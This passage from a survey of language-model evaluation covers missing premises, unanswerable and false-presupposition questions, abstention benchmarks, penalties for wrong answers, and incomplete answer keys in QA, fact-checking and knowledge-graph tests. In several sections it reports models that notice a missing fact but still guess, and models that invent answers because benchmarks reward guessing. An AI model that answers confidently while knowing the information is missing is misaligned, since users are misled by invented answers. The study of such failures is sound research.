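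Omissions are harder to find when the two texts use different words. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave models the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. They measured how often a model scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, where chance is 50%. Across eight task setups, the models did so 79% to 94% of the time when the note contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

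Rewording the instructions didn't make detection of omissions usable. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more, but the better of two versions still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes. Fox and colleagues argue that the list helps because it gives the model something specific to look for.

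A question about one named fact specifies what to look for, so noticing that the fact is absent should be easier than finding an unspecified gap. In a long document, though, a wrong "no" may mean that the model overlooked a fact that was there, rather than that it wrongly treated the document as complete. A test-builder can separate these two failures by including questions whose answer is "yes" and by also asking the model whether the document contains the fact and whether it is complete for the question.

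## Asking questions whose answers need facts the prompt omits

Some questions depend on a fact that the prompt leaves out altogether, known as a missing premise. When a missing premise blocks a derivation, a labelling program that follows the closed-world assumption puts "false" in the answer key. That label is wrong or misleading for all four of these questions:

| Why the premise is missing | Question | A good reply |
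|---|---|---|
| It is common knowledge | The nail is made of iron. Does it conduct electricity? | Yes. |
| Only the user knows it | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. Is 50 mg the right dose for my dog? | Only if she weighs 10 kg. How heavy is she? |
| Nobody can supply it | Did Julius Caesar sneeze on his tenth birthday? | Nobody knows. |
| The question presupposes something false | Has the San Andreas Fault stopped erupting? | It never erupted. It's a fault, not a volcano. |

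Suppose a prompt says that a nail is made of iron and asks whether it conducts electricity, but omits the fact that iron does. "False" is wrong about the nail. "Unknown" is also wrong if the test allows general knowledge, but right if the model may use only the text.

The dog question adapts an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). "False" is wrong if the dog weighs 10 kg. "Unknown" is the right label, though asking for her weight is more useful. "Unknown" would be wrong if the answer didn't depend on the missing weight. For example, a dog twice as heavy needs twice the dose, whatever this one weighs.

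Caesar either sneezed on a given day or didn't, and a lack of records is no evidence that he didn't. The correct answer is "unknown" until somebody finds evidence. Nobody is likely to find evidence of a sneeze, but people do solve open problems in mathematics, so an answer key that labels those problems "unknown" needs to include the date of that label.

The fault example comes from *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions* (Wang and Blanco, 2025), where the question is when the fault last erupted. A logician could defend answering "false" to "the fault has stopped erupting" by reading it as "the fault used to erupt and no longer does". But a closed-world answer key would then mark "the fault has not stopped erupting" as true, and most readers would conclude that the fault is still erupting. Answering "unknown" wrongly suggests that the fault may once have erupted.

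Many collections of questions put several of these cases under one label. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) classified 800 unanswerable questions in six languages and found that some had answers elsewhere on the web, while others rested on false premises or were too vague to answer. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts examined 573 questions that a company's privacy policy left unanswered. They thought it reasonable to expect the policy to answer 95.7% of the relevant and clearly worded ones. For those questions, "the policy doesn't say" is useful information, whereas "no" could falsely reassure someone who asked whether the company sells their data.

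### Using common knowledge

If the answer key for the nail question is "unknown", a model that correctly answers "yes" from outside knowledge is marked wrong. If the key is "true", a model that relies only on the text gets no credit. The instructions therefore have to state what outside knowledge the model may use.

Banning all outside knowledge is impractical, because nobody can read without knowing what words mean. A workable rule lets the model use word meanings and general knowledge of how things work, but not facts about particular people, places or events unless the text gives them. Under this rule, the model can conclude that the nail conducts electricity. Test designers who want a stricter rule can use invented words, or properties with no natural connection, such as "kind" and "round" in RuleTaker.

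A yes-or-no answer key can hide the fact that a passage lacks the information needed to answer a question. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators re-examined questions whose original answers were all "yes" or "no". They marked 9% of the questions from the TyDi QA collection and 13% of those from BoolQ-X as unanswerable. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the passage never mentioned Australia. Whoever wrote the original answer may have already known it or may have treated the missing fact as a "no", but the key doesn't show which.

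### Filling in the premise

Mo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning*, describe OpenIKLR, a system that supplies missing common knowledge, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Let Γ be the premises in the text and φ the conclusion in question, and write ⊨ for "entails". When Γ alone doesn't entail φ, the system looks for a smallest set of extra premises Δ such that

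Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ φ

and every statement in Δ is true in the world. For the nail, it works like this:

1. A language model translates the text and the question into logic.
2. A theorem prover tries to derive that the nail conducts electricity, and fails.
3. The model proposes "iron can conduct electricity". The prover fails again, because nothing connects a material's properties with those of an object made from it.
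4. The model adds "objects conduct electricity if they are made of conductive material", and the proof succeeds.
5. The model checks whether the added premises are true. If they are, the system answers "true".

The system makes up to four attempts to complete the premises. If it still lacks enough support for "true", it often uses the model's ordinary step-by-step answer instead.

The fifth step, the fact check, is essential because a suitable premise can prove anything. For example, "Iron objects are edible" would prove that the nail is edible. In the first round, the fact check rejected 80% of the completions that had passed the prover, and it still rejected 44% in the fourth. However, a language model does the checking, so a false premise could pass if the model classifies it as true.

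To test OpenIKLR, Mo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 identify premises that were common or real-world knowledge in FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval, another collection of logic problems, and then removed them. In the hardest version, 90% of the problems were incomplete. On Multi-LogiEval, OpenIKLR raised GPT-5's accuracy from 52.8% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 67.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 50.6% to 68.5%. The gains on FOLIO were smaller, from 80.3% to 84.5% for GPT-5 and from 83.4% to 90.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

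Asking for as few extra premises as possible also helped. On Multi-LogiEval, this cut the average number DeepSeek added from 6.2 to 1.8 and raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.5%. Looking up related statements in a database worked less well. Human experts judged only 2% of 100 retrieval results both necessary and sufficient for the conclusion.

LINC, an older method that translates the text into logic and uses a prover, scored 20.7% on the same Multi-LogiEval problems with DeepSeek. Mo and colleagues explain that such solvers often return "unknown" or "false" because they lack the removed premises. But "unknown" is correct if only the text counts and the removed premise was essential, so part of LINC's low score reflects the test's rule about background knowledge rather than bad logic. Translation errors probably account for some of the rest, since they caused 79% of the failures Mo and colleagues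 inspected in their own system.

### Hiding the names

A test-builder can instead try to make background knowledge useless. *Constrained Fact Verification for FEVER* (Pratapa, Jayanthi and Nerella, 2020) tries this with FEVER, a collection of claims that a model must check against sentences from Wikipedia and label "supports", "refutes" or "not enough info". Language models also train on Wikipedia, so a model may recognise a claim as true without using the evidence. What it learned may also be out of date. For example, the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon was true until July 2019.

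Pratapa and colleagues replaced the names in the evidence pages' titles with markers wherever they appeared in the claim and the evidence, so "David Carradine was not in Kung Fu" became "ent0 was not in ent1". Accuracy fell for all three models tested, from 77.3% to 73.2% for the simplest, which was based on BERT.

That drop overstates how much the model relied on memory, because the markers were also unfamiliar. When Pratapa and colleagues trained the same model on text with markers, it scored 75.7% on the anonymized test, recovering 2.5 of the 4.1 points. The anonymization was also incomplete. The evidence for the Carradine claim still mentions a Shaolin monk called Kwai Chang Caine in a 1970s television series, enough to identify the show.

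Pratapa and colleagues also tried to teach the models to rely on the text by training them first on RuleTaker puzzles, with "not enough info" as the label for anything unprovable. This lowered the BERT model's accuracy on ordinary FEVER to 74.8%, and they concluded that world knowledge helps with the task. One reason may be that FEVER's labels require some world knowledge. For example, the evidence for the claim that Roman Atwood is a "content creator" describes him as a YouTube personality and vlogger, so a reader has to know what a vlogger does.

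Hiding names turns "the nail is made of iron" into "ent0 is made of iron", which still allows a model to use what it knows about iron. The method suits tests that exclude facts about particular people and places but allow general knowledge.

Pratapa and colleagues call their setting "closed-world" because the evidence is the only permitted source of facts. Mo and colleagues use the term for problems whose text contains every premise needed. Both meanings differ from Reiter's, because a model restricted to the text can still answer "not enough info", as FEVER requires, whereas under Reiter's assumption it would have to answer "false". A model told to "make the closed-world assumption" could give either answer, so it is safer to specify separately whether it may use outside knowledge and how it should answer when facts are missing.

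### Questions that a passage can't answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which made unanswerable questions a standard part of reading tests. In the first version of SQuAD, every question had an answer in the passage, so a system could pick the phrase that looked most likely. For the second version, paid workers wrote 53,775 questions that their passages did not answer. Each question had to concern the passage's topic, and the passage had to contain a plausible wrong answer. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the treaty's name, which the passage doesn't give, and the plausible wrong answer is the name of the act.

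About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from people as well as models, exactly matched the plausible answer included as bait. The best model had an F1 score of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people. A system that never answered would have scored 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions were unanswerable.

The sample questions from SQuAD 2.0 show that the label "unanswerable" covers different kinds of questions. "Who discovered *Y. pestis*?" accompanies a sentence about researchers who linked the bacterium to the Black Death in 2011. "Alexandre Yersin" is the correct answer, but a model that gives it is marked wrong because the question is labeled unanswerable. Another question asks after which battle Union forces left Jacksonville for good, but according to the passage they returned and held the city until the end of the war. A good reply would point out the false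 presupposition, but SQuAD 2.0 gives the same credit for a bare "unanswerable".

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the "unanswerable" questions and found that seven had answers. Writing a question that a passage doesn't answer is harder than it looks, because the writer has to rule out every answer the passage might imply.

### Removing one number

Arithmetic problems make it easier to be sure that something is missing. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give an exact definition. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from premises P. Removing a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if

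|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P ∖ {Pᵢ}, Q)| ≠ 1

so the full premises give exactly one answer and the reduced ones don't. In one of their source problems, James runs three sprints three times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres. Without the length of a sprint, his weekly distance could be anything.

The definition relies on ordinary entailment. Under the closed-world assumption, removing "Bob is big" from the puzzle about Bob would change the answer to "Is Bob green?" from "yes" to "no". The question would still have exactly one answer, so no fact would count as missing. In James's problem, an omitted sprint length would still count as missing, because the assumption supplies no default length.

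Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 grade-school problems. They counted how often a model identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for more information. They also measured the length of the replies in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number removed | Identified the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
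| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The last three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and two of them rarely reported that it was missing. Asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek R1 generated thousands of tokens and answered "2". Fan and colleagues take such results as a sign that reasoning models lack critical thinking. But o1 did slightly better than any non-reasoning model in the table, so long reasoning doesn't by itself prevent a model from detecting missing information.

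Reasoning models often detected early that information was missing but still tried to guess what the user meant. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain from answering the latter.

### A wider test of abstention

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers missing details in the context, unclear intentions, false premises and questions with no known answer. It also includes questions whose answers depend on taste and questions about events after a model's training. Questions that omit only common knowledge aren't among the categories, since a model with that knowledge should just answer.

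Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set. Larger versions of Llama did no better than smaller ones. Two models with added reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, although their accuracy on answerable problems improved. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer.

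The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are little evidence of how current models perform. A model that never answers would get perfect recall, but when these models abstained, they were usually right to do so.

AbstentionBench's arithmetic items also differ from those of Fan and colleagues. The benchmark deletes everything before the final question, so James's problem would become "How many total meters does he run a week?" A model can detect that something is missing without doing any arithmetic. When only one number is removed, the model has to identify which quantities the answer needs.

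### Asking for the missing fact

When the user can supply the missing fact, the best reply is often a question. ClosureBench's ask-or-act items test whether a model asks, and *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether it asks for the right fact. Each incomplete problem in QuestBench lacks one fact that would settle it, and the model chooses which question to ask from a list.

A question is sufficient only if every possible answer settles the problem. Suppose the problem is whether Bob is kind, given that Bob is round, young round people are kind, and people who aren't young are not kind. "Is Bob young?" is sufficient because "yes" makes him kind and "no" makes him not kind. Without the last rule, as in the original puzzle, "no" would leave the answer unknown. ProofWriter's similar task requires only a fact that would make a given statement true.

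The best model tested, o1-preview, chose a correct question for 91% of the arithmetic word problems but only 50% of the logic puzzles. The two scores aren't directly comparable, since an arithmetic problem has between three and four options on average and a logic puzzle has 38. Still, a simple program that follows the rules backwards for up to ten steps solves 99.8% of the logic puzzles.

A model can solve a complete problem but still fail to identify what is missing from an incomplete one. Li and colleagues restored the missing fact in each of 1,150 logic puzzles and asked GPT-4o for the answer. It solved at least one completed version of every puzzle, but it picked a correct question to ask for only 27% of the incomplete ones.

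Some of the block-stacking planning problems can be solved without asking a question, because the shortest plan is the same whatever the unstated facts are. These problems are a useful control, because without them a model could learn to ask about any fact the prompt omits, including facts that don't affect the plan.

### Questions that presuppose something false

Checking the facts stated in a question doesn't reliably reveal a false presupposition. Wang and Blanco give the example "Why are ice cubes mostly clear but icebergs are white?" Both observations are true, but in their view the questioner wrongly assumes that things made of the same material should be the same colour.

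Their method has a model list every assumption a question makes, 4.7 on average, and check each one. For the San Andreas question, the model lists three: the fault is a geological feature, it can erupt, and it has erupted at a known time. The last two are false, so the model can explain what is wrong with the question.

GPT-4o and o1 classified 570 questions that people had typed into Google by whether they contained a false assumption, as half of them did. From the question alone, GPT-4o was correct on 72.3% and o1 on 75.1%. GPT-4o's score rose to 86.0% when it also received evidence selected by people. Many of its errors therefore came from not knowing or not recalling the relevant fact, rather than from accepting the question's assumptions.

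Questions with false presuppositions can be simpler to handle when they ask for a list. Wang and Blanco mention "Which countries border Kansas?", which should be answered by saying that Kansas has no international border. With a complete map, "none" is a correct answer and also corrects the assumption. "When did the fault last erupt?" has no such answer because faults don't erupt, so its answer key needs an explanation or a separate label for false presuppositions.

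### "Unknown" and "I'm not sure"

The logical label "unknown" is a claim about what follows from the premises, while "I'm not sure" describes the solver's state of mind. A solver can be certain that the label is correct. For example, anyone who has worked through the puzzle about Bob will be certain that "Bob is kind" is unknown. Someone who gives up on a 20-step proof, however, may be unsure about a statement that the premises prove true.

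Tests often give the model one phrase for both being uncertain and knowing that the prompt lacks a needed fact. In one QuestBench experiment, the model should answer "not sure" if a problem lacks such a fact, even if it is certain that the fact is missing. GPT-4o answered "not sure" on 0.7% of the planning problems, though that was the correct answer for 41.8% of them. These results don't show whether it failed to notice the gaps or felt sure of its wrong answers. AbstentionBench counts both "I don't know" and a precise account of what the prompt lacks as abstention. *CalibraRL* (2026) likewise trains models that answer questions from documents to say "I don't know" when uncertain, with no separate reply for documents that don't contain the answer.

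*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a judging model that labels a reply "unanswerable" if the tested model cites insufficient information, "abstain" if it declines for any other reason, and "answer" otherwise.

The wording of the instructions can change which meaning a model adopts. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms*, gave models logic problems with the labels "true", "false" and "unknown". When the prompt defined each label, GPT-4o got 63% of the true and false items right and 27% of the unknown ones. When the prompt only listed the labels, the figures were 12% and 70%. Half of the items were unknown, so the two changes nearly cancelled out and overall accuracy fell only from 45% to 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such reversal.

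### Why guessing pays

Most marking schemes give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 on average, and abstaining earns 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models go on inventing answers after training meant to stop them because developers optimize them for tests marked this way. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit.

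Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the prompt. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − c(1 − p)

With a penalty of 3, the 50% guess has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so abstaining is better. Answering is better only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 75% here. To set a threshold t, the test-builder chooses c = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

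In a test with the label "unknown", this scheme works only if abstaining is a separate option:

| Reply | Key: true | Key: false | Key: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| "False" | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| "The premises don't settle it" | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| "I'm not sure" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a test-builder merges the last two replies into "unknown" and always scores it 0, as an abstention, a perfect reasoner can score at most 67% when the correct answer to a third of the items is "unknown". If "unknown" instead scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, consider a model that assigns 79% probability to "true" and 20% to "unknown". Its expected score is 0.16 for answering "true" and 0.20 for answering "unknown", so it should answer "unknown" even though its confidence in "true" is above the 75% threshold.

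SQuAD 2.0 avoids the second problem by scoring "unanswerable" like any other answer, so it earns nothing if the passage contains the answer. But the benchmark has no option for "I'm not sure", so a system that has ruled out "unanswerable" and rates two phrases about equally likely does best by guessing between them.

### What a penalty can't fix

A penalty helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in its answers but right half the time will still answer when a wrong answer loses 3 points, and will lose a point per question on average. Penalties also don't help a model that fails to detect the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues' argument fits the reasoning models that detected a missing number and answered anyway. It explains less about GPT-4o's results on the logic puzzles in QuestBench, where its instructions were to choose a question and it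 usually chose the wrong one.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt stated penalties, so that developers have a reason to train for them. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea of stating payoffs in the prompt to existing models, without retraining them or redesigning benchmarks. A model can abstain more often without following a stated threshold, a distinction made in the title of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). For example, a model that skipped 30% of the questions at random would be no more reliable on the rest. To check for this, a test-builder can run the same items with several penalties. With a penalty of 3, at least 75% of the model's answers should be right, and with a penalty of 9, at least 90%.

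High penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. In the sample of unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, 7% of the labels were wrong. At that error rate, a perfect reasoner averages 0.93 per item without penalties, but 0.93 − 0.63 = 0.30 with a penalty of 9. Annotators found 13% of BoolQ-X questions unanswerable. If that share of labels is wrong, the same reasoner averages −0.30 with the penalty and would do better to abstain from the whole test. The threshold should therefore stay well below the share of labels that the test-builder believes are right.

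## Marking answers against an incomplete list of correct ones

A test can depend on the closed-world assumption even if none of its questions involve missing facts. Evaluators often look for an answer in an answer key and mark it wrong if it isn't there. This treats the key as a complete list of correct answers, which it rarely is for open-ended questions.

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 100 questions. The key contains 60% of A's right answers and 85% of B's.

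| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 70 |
| Right answers in the key (the score) | 54 | 59.5 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 36 | 10.5 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 |

B wins by 5.5 points, although A is better by 20. (The half-answers are averages over many such tests.)

Let t be the share of a system's answers that are true, and k the share of those true answers that the key contains. If the key contains nothing false, the score is t × k. The better system A loses whenever

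k_A / k_B < t_B / t_A

Here the left side is 0.71 and the right side is 0.78. If k were the same for both systems, their scores would be too low but in the right order. k is similar to the recall of a knowledge base, but it depends on the system as well as the key, because two systems can give different true answers to the same question. Penalizing wrong answers makes the distortion worse, as it does with wrong labels.

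### Short answers

One question in NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions, asks what Beijing was previously called. The key contains "Peking", so exact-match marking rejects "Jicheng", another former name. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They collected the answers of 12 systems to 301 of the questions, which gave 1,490 different question-and-answer pairs. Two people judged each pair without knowing which system had produced it or whether the answer was in the key, and a third settled their 202 disagreements. Here are five of the systems:

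| System | Exact match | After re-marking | Right answers in the key (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | 18% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in prompt | 33.9% | 75.8% | 45% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 73% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 74% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 78% |

EMDR² ranked first under exact match, and InstructGPT with examples ranked 11th. After re-marking, InstructGPT with examples ranked first and DPR fell from tenth to last. The systems are long out of date, but their results show how far k can vary when one system answers in sentences and another copies short phrases from a document.

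Of the 493 right answers that exact match had rejected, about half meant the same as an answer in the key. Another 21% answered questions that have many correct answers. One such question asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and its key omitted the US Postal Service. In 15% of cases, the answer and the key differed in precision ("1960" and "July 4, 1960"), and 14% involved ambiguous questions or mistakes in the key. More flexible matching can fix differences in wording, but someone has to find the answers missing from the key.

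The choice of marking method can change how systems rank on one benchmark but not on another. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared exact-style matching with human marking for five systems. The two methods ranked the systems in the same order on TriviaQA, but all five changed rank on Natural Questions.

Audits from 2026 find smaller changes in model rankings, but still many acceptable answers marked wrong. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) examined questions about images. On one benchmark, ST-VQA, 47.7% of InternVL3's answers that the official marking counted as wrong were acceptable. Correcting the marking barely changed the ranking of the four models tested, with one swap between neighbours on each of two other benchmarks. But the average correction on ST-VQA was 9.2 points, and the official scores of the closest two models were only 1.4 points apart,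 so those scores were weak evidence about which of the two was better.

A multiple-choice key can also be incomplete if two options are equally defensible. In *From Small to Large* (2026), which compares 12 models on medical questions, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the key for 612 questions. It flagged 136, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, upheld 125 of the flags. Dropping those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking one tie. Part of that rise would have occurred even if the key had been right, because the audit concentrated on questions that all the models missed or on which the top four disagreed. Stronger evidence against the key comes from 94 questions on which no model chose the keyed answer and at least eight chose the same alternative. The second reviewer upheld the flags on 59 of them.

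An audit is more useful if it also records why each answer was marked wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent mistakes into three groups: the model was wrong, the grader rejected a right answer, or the benchmark was faulty. A question that omits a necessary assumption belongs in the last group. As models approach a perfect score, the last two groups can make up most of the remaining "errors".

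### Claims that the source doesn't mention

Nobody can write a key that lists every true sentence a model might include in a biography. Evaluators instead split the text into short claims and check each one against a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this the standard method. A text's score is

supported claims / all claims

and a system's score is the average over the texts it agrees to write. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had annotators check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%.

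It is tempting to conclude that 28.5% of PerplexityAI's claims were false. In fact, annotators rejected about 16% of its claims as irrelevant and 12% as unsupported. Min and colleagues then looked at 30 of the unsupported claims:

- A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13.
- Wikipedia didn't mention seven.
- Five were subjective.
- Three were annotation errors, typically because the supporting text was on another page.
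- One was irrelevant, and one exposed an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

If these 30 are typical, Wikipedia directly contradicted only about 5% of what PerplexityAI wrote.

Min and colleagues call the seven unmentioned claims "page-level contradictions", reasoning that Wikipedia should have mentioned the fact if it were true. This inference is reasonable for one of their examples, the claim that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, since neither her page nor the film's connects the two. It is much weaker for the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has donated to charities, because a page about an actor may well leave that out.

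The same problem affects comparisons between subjects. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. ChatGPT probably invented more about obscure people, but their Wikipedia pages may also omit more true facts, and a score based on only two verdicts can't separate these causes.

Later versions of the method have changed how the score is calculated more often than how claims are judged. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the rule that a claim is either supported or not. *FactReasoner* (2025) describes F1@K, a measure that addresses a different weakness, which is that a system can raise its score by writing only a few safe claims. F1@K combines precision with a recall term that rises until the text contains K supported claims. In the paper's example, six of 14 claims are supported, so precision is 0.43, and F1@K is 0.57 when K = 7.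 If four of the other eight claims were true but missing from the source, a complete source would raise F1@K to 0.83.

A third verdict makes the gap visible. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting from one subject and following the links it generated. They sampled 1,000 articles, found Wikipedia pages for 567 of the subjects, and had another model label the claims. It found 68.4% supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% with insufficient evidence. The results changed with the number of links from the first article:

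| Links from the first article | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

Two-verdict scoring would show accuracy falling from 94% to 56%, while leaving out the "insufficient" claims would show almost no decline. Saeed and Razniewski favour the second reading and say that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about remoter subjects. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because Wikipedia is unlikely to contradict an invented detail about an obscure subject. Inventions could therefore also produce a rising "insufficient" share and a flat "refuted" share. If the verdicts are accurate, they establish only that between 68.4% and 98.8% of the claims in the sample are true.

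The third verdict also helps compare systems. On 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia topics, Saeed and Razniewski's articles had 86.0% of their claims supported, against 79.1% for Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. Claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted accounted for 5.8 points of this 6.9-point difference. Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long, so they may contain more true detail that Wikipedia lacks. But Grokipedia also did worse on refuted claims, with 1.8% against 0.8%.

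Checkers with three or more verdicts define those verdicts differently. *ElementCheck* (2026) uses "not enough evidence" both for claims that the search results don't cover and for claims on which the results conflict. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) counts a substantive absence of evidence as "refute", because it puts the burden of proof on the claim. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program changes any verdict that fails its validation rules to "not enough information", so the label can reflect a poorly justified verdict as well as a gap in the source.

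| Checker | Evidence contradicts the claim | Evidence is missing | Evidence conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | not supported | not supported | assumed not to happen |
| *ElementCheck* | refute | not enough evidence | not enough evidence |
| *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* | refute | refute | uncertain |
| *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* | refuted | not enough information | conflicting evidence |

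Two papers can therefore report different "refuted" rates for the same text without disagreeing about any of the evidence.

### True links missing from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a knowledge base whose facts link pairs of things, such as a town and the province it is in. Models that complete knowledge graphs predict missing links. To test one, researchers hide some known facts, have the model rank every possible answer to a question about each hidden fact, and check how high it ranks the hidden answer. A common measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank across the hidden answers. The evaluator first removes the other known answers from each ranking so that they don't push the hidden answer down, but can't remove true answers that the graph lacks.

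*Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a model that ranked the sports in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The hidden answers, swimming and sailing, both had rank 5, below water polo, boxing, dressage and show jumping, so the model's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on this question was 0.20. But those four sports were also part of the Games. The MRR rose to 0.82 when Yang and colleagues added them and two lower-ranked sports to the answer key.

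*Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Moon, Kang and Ko, 2026) gives a more recent example. When asked what is located in Quebec, a model ranked the hidden answer, the town of Rosemère, 146th. Removing the 137 known answers above it raised Rosemère to 9th. Seven of the eight answers still above it were also in Quebec, so its rank should have been 2nd.

Even a perfect model can't score well against such a key. Suppose it puts all the true answers first, in random order, and m of them are missing from the key. With the other known answers removed, a hidden answer competes only with those m, so its rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to m + 1. Its expected reciprocal rank is

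(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m + 1)) / (m + 1)

With 15 missing answers, this is 0.21.

Yang and colleagues extend the calculation to imperfect models. If a question has N true answers, each is missing from the key with probability β, and the model recognises each true answer with probability ℓ, then the expected MRR is approximately

(ln ℓ + ln β + ln(N + 2) + 0.577) / (β(N + 1))

When there are 43 true answers and 35% of them are missing from the list, a perfect model scores about 0.22 and one that recognises 70% of the answers scores about 0.19. This large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score, which chance can easily reverse. Under the same conditions, ranking two models correctly with at most a 5% risk of error takes at least 1,140 test questions if their values of ℓ differ by 0.05, and 28,500 if they differ by 0.01.

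Adding more questions doesn't help if the missing facts are related to what a model predicts. If researchers have already used one type of model to fill gaps in the graph, the facts still missing will tend to be those that this type can't find. Fewer of its correct answers will then be marked wrong, giving it an unfair advantage over other types.

To test their theory, Yang and colleagues generated family trees with 192,532 facts, so that they knew every true answer, and then deleted some of the facts. Some stronger models then scored lower than weaker ones. They recommend also using measures that fall more gradually with rank, because a few unlisted answers at the top then lower the score less. Moon and colleagues ran a similar test with 10 versions of two models and found that one of these measures still changed the models' order substantially when a quarter of the test facts were missing.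 Their own measure, PROBE, preserved the order well, though on an artificial graph from which they had removed the facts themselves.

### Documents that nobody judged

A search engine may choose from millions of documents, too many for anyone to read for every query. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, made pooling the standard solution. The organisers combine the top results of many systems, have assessors judge that pool, and count every document outside it as irrelevant. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, call the unjudged documents "holes" and note that the number of holes in a system's results depends heavily on how the pool was made. A system whose results went into the pool has an advantage over one that came later.

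Pooling takes a lot of human labor, even for a small collection. For *SnapBench* (2026), a test of searching with photos, ten annotators judged about 34,000 pairs of queries and items. Each completed 3,000 practice items before the 3,400 real ones. For each query, they judged 30 candidates, or 0.3% of the 9,085 items in the collection. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) reports that judgments became less complete that year because the sets of relevant documents grew while the assessment budget stayed about the same.

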